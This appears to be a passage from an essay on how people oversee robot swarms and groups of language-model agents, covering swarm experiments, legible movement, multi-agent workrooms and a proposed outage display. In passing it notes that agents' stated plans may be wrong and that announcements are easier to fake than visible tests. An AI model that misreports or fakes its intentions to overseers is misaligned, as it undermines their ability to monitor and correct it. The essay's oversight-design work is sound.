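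The pairs' scores did not differ significantly between modes, including the mode that gave no information. The study had only nine pairs, and everyone improved with practice, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, it gives no evidence that the extra information people liked helped them finish the job.

Designers therefore need to decide what to leave out. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) proposes ten principles, including that people should not have to remember what the interface could show them and that the interface should help them direct their attention. In the tablet app described earlier, marked hazards stayed on the map, trapped robots turned yellow, lost robots turned light blue, and the timer changed colour near the end.

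In nearly 94 percent of tasks, more than half of the robots were still working at the end, and in nearly 67 percent, more than half reached the target. These figures don't show how much the principles helped, because the robots could search without a person and the researchers did not compare the app with another design or with an unassisted swarm.

### Giving the group time to settle

A person who understands a group may still intervene at the wrong time. When robots work independently, each one usually does worse the longer its operator ignores it. But leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command can improve the result, because its members are still adjusting to one another. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this effect "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*.

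Suppose three robots in a line are told to head north, and they misread the direction by −9, 0 and 9 degrees. If they average with their neighbours at the same rate as the three agents estimating the start of the outage, the gap between the outer robots shrinks from 18 degrees to 12, then 8, then 5.3. A new command causes new errors, so the gap can return to 18. An operator who keeps sending new commands because the robots disagree may therefore be preventing them from agreeing.

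The experiment in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012) used a swarm of this kind. Twenty-one people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre square containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so it helped to keep the swarm together. In two of the three conditions, commands took ten seconds to arrive and the display was ten seconds out of date. In one of these two, the display also showed where each robot was likely to be by the time a new command took visible effect.

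| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Heading commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (λ₂) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command did, which kept the swarm better connected. People still found fewer targets because they were steering with old information. Predictions removed most of this loss, and the swarm stayed well connected. The experiment supports the idea that waiting helps keep a swarm together, but it doesn't show that people would have found more targets just by waiting longer.

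Later work cited by Walker found that people can learn to time their commands better, at least for a swarm that changes formation. According to Roundtree and colleagues, people learned faster when the display showed the swarm's overall pattern than when it showed only individual positions.

A group of language-model agents can need time for similar reasons. Suppose the overseer writes in the incident file at 14:12, "Check the address table before adding servers." B reads this and starts a test, but A is in the middle of a long operation, has not read the file and keeps adding servers. A minute later, the overseer sees A's servers starting and orders everyone to stop work in the west. B then abandons the test that would have settled the question.

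To avoid this, the overseer needs to see which agents have read the last instruction and whether their views are still changing. If agent A is about to delete data, the overseer should stop it at once, even if the other agents are still adjusting. A group can also settle on the wrong answer. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people got the best results by interfering little when a swarm's information was reliable and more when it was inaccurate or incomplete. So how long the overseer should wait also depends on the quality of the group's information.

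### Movement that reveals a goal

The agents can also make the overseer's job easier by acting in ways that show their goals. Roboticists call a movement legible if a person watching can infer its goal early. Capelli and colleagues have studied legibility in groups of robots.

Suppose a group of robots is heading for the left of two doors. The shortest path begins almost straight ahead, so for the first few metres the movement fits both doors. If the robots curve to the left at once, they travel further but reveal their goal sooner. An observer who starts with no preference can update on the movement:

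P(left | movement) = P(movement | left) / (P(movement | left) + P(movement | right))

If the first part of the path is equally likely for both doors, the probability that the robots are heading for the left one stays at 0.5. If an early curve is four times as likely for robots heading left as for robots heading right, the probability rises to 0.8. Robots in a group also have to move consistently, because if half curve left while the rest go straight, they could seem to be planning to split up.

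Walker's results suggest this would help most in the early stages of flocking. In the first half of each trial, predictions for flocking robots had an average overlap of only 25 percent, compared with 34 percent for gathering and 63 percent for dispersing. A flock needs time to agree on a direction, so its early movement gives little indication of its goal.

Language-model agents can likewise order their actions so that their purpose is clear. In the repair that worked from a shared task list, B seemed to be cutting off half the website until C undid the release. The group could first have tested the corrected address table on a single idle server. This might have taken a minute longer, but the overseer would have known that a repair was under way before any links closed. Announcing the plan would also have been an option, and a quicker one, but an announcement is easier to fake than a test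 that the overseer can see succeed.

### From formations to arguments

A display can summarise a robot swarm with an ellipse that shows its centre and spread, because the robots' locations can be averaged. If seven language-model agents blame overload and one blames a wrong address, their diagnoses cannot be averaged. The swarm display can usually ignore a robot far from the others, but an agent that disagrees with the others may have the only fact that matters. A display for language-model agents therefore has to show the main views and the reasons for them.

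Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, proposes a workroom for a nuclear power plant where several language-model agents and human operators share communication spaces while the plant is running. One agent watches alarms, another finds procedures, a third summarises what the operators say, and a reviewer challenges weak claims. The agents advise the operators, who keep control of the plant. Hildebrandt draws on research into conversation, teamwork and automation, but did not test the design with operators.

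A language-model agent works from a snapshot of the conversation and doesn't notice what happens while it is writing, so an answer that was reasonable at 10:14 can be dangerous by 10:16. Agents can also form different beliefs in separate threads. In Hildebrandt's example, one thread discusses a procedure on the assumption that a pump is available, while another has already established that it isn't. Each discussion makes sense by itself, so an overseer who reads only one would not notice the problem.

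Silence is hard to interpret too, because an agent may have nothing to add, or it may have crashed, run out of time or never received the question. In a control room, people can often see that a colleague is absent or overloaded. In a workroom of agents, the display has to show when an agent is absent or overloaded, or people may take a missing answer for agreement. Hildebrandt proposes that an agent which chooses not to speak should log a short message with its reason.

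An operator who returns after a break needs more than a transcript. In Hildebrandt's workroom, the operator could see, for example, what has changed, what the agents disagree about, which claims have support in current data and which decisions are waiting for a person. The operator could also pause the agents while checking the evidence. Hildebrandt warns that if people have to read the agents' conversation continuously, the system has only replaced analysis with monitoring.

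The proposal is convincing about what can go wrong, but its features would give operators more to learn and watch. During an alarm, they would have to attend to the reviewer's objections and the agents' reasons for silence as well. Patel's participants liked having everything available but scored no better with it, so operators' approval of such a workroom wouldn't be enough to show that it helps them.

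### Can anyone follow more than ten agents?

Tom Davenport, who writes about management and technology, claimed in September 2026 that nobody can follow more than about ten agents. Whether this is right depends on what "follow" means.

One meaning is giving each agent attention when it needs it. Suppose an agent can safely work alone for T minutes and then needs a minutes of the overseer's time. While it works, the overseer has to attend to the other N − 1 agents, so (N − 1)a can't be more than T. The largest manageable number is therefore

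N = 1 + T/a

If agents need three minutes of attention after every 27 minutes of work, one person can oversee at most ten. The limit rises to 41 if they can work alone for two hours, and falls to three if they need help every six minutes. The formula assumes that the agents are independent and that the overseer loses no time when switching between them. Neither is true of agents working on the same outage, where correcting one agent may change what another should do. Ten may be a fair estimate for some kinds of work, but people don't have a fixed limit that applies to every kind.

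Taking in a group's state can also mean knowing what the group as a whole is doing. Roundtree's participants answered 90 percent of questions correctly about 800 drones. But the display showed them at most 20 icons, for four collectives and up to 16 sites, and nobody asked them to find a single faulty drone. An operator's limit may depend more on the number of separate things to track than on the number of robots.

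A third meaning is understanding each agent's reasoning, and even ten agents may be too many for that. In the DiLLS test, developers who had only a plain log of five agents' work rarely all reported the same failure, even with 20 minutes per run. An overseer in a live incident may have much less time.

An overseer could supervise a thousand agents divided between two competing explanations more easily than six agents that each have their own. Reliable checks, such as the Fermat project's proof grader, also reduce the overseer's work. No such grader exists for diagnoses of an outage, so the overseer has to judge more of them personally.

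Several people can share the work. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) argues that a swarm is likely to produce more information than one operator can take in, and that operators who share a swarm need to see one another's intentions. Otherwise, one overseer might tell C to undo the release while another tells B to keep the region unchanged for inspection.

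### A display for the outage

In the larger version of the outage, A has six helpers that all read the same server logs, which makes nine agents with B and C. At 14:10, the overseer might see this:

| Line | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| Leading belief | Western servers overloaded (7 of 9 agents, one source: server logs, read at 14:06) |
| Dissent | Login requests go to an address where nothing answers (B, network data, 14:08) |
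| No view yet | C is checking releases and last read the incident file at 14:03 |
| Next action | A will start four western servers at 14:15 |
| Still changing? | 2 of 9 agents have read B's finding |

The first line follows Roundtree's icons in showing how much support an option has instead of listing its supporters. It also counts sources to avoid double counting agents that read the same logs.

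The second line is needed because a group of language-model agents has no average position. Hildebrandt warns that a summary can remove the disagreement that later matters. If dozens of agents disagreed, the line would have to group their objections and protect the least supported one as much as the most popular. The third line keeps the overseer from counting C's silence as agreement.

The line about the next action supports prediction, which Wattearachchi's study linked to better performance. That line should come from the agents' scheduled actions where possible, because an agent's description of its plans may be wrong. The last line applies the lesson of neglect benevolence. Six of the seven agents that blame overload have not yet read B's finding, so their agreement is a poor guide to what they will think in two minutes. The overseer could delay A's servers and wait before giving any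 other order.

The times matter because every line can go out of date. In the swarm experiment, people working with a ten-second delay in each direction found 16 percent fewer targets. Language-model agents may take minutes to respond, so a line should fade or carry a warning once newer evidence arrives. Here, C read the file at 14:03, before anything else on the screen happened, so the overseer can tell that C doesn't know about B's finding.

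Everything else can stay one click away. Roundtree's participants often opened windows for details that the icons didn't show, and the developers who used DiLLS needed the raw log when a summary puzzled them. Clicking B's line should open the network data, and clicking the leading belief should open the logs that all seven agents read.

These choices combine findings from different tasks, and most of the evidence comes from robots and students, so the display would need its own test. Researchers could give half of the participants the display and the other half the plain incident file, then pause the outage and hide the screen. They could then ask participants who disagrees with the leading belief, how many separate sources support it, and whether logins will recover if A starts the servers. Hildebrandt suggests testing people who return after an absence, which would show whether the display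 lets them catch up.

The test should include outages in which the majority is right, since a display that draws attention to dissent could make people stop good repairs. In some runs, the display should also be wrong about what the agents believe, for example by leaving out B's finding. The researchers could count how many participants notice and measure how long they take to open the original messages.
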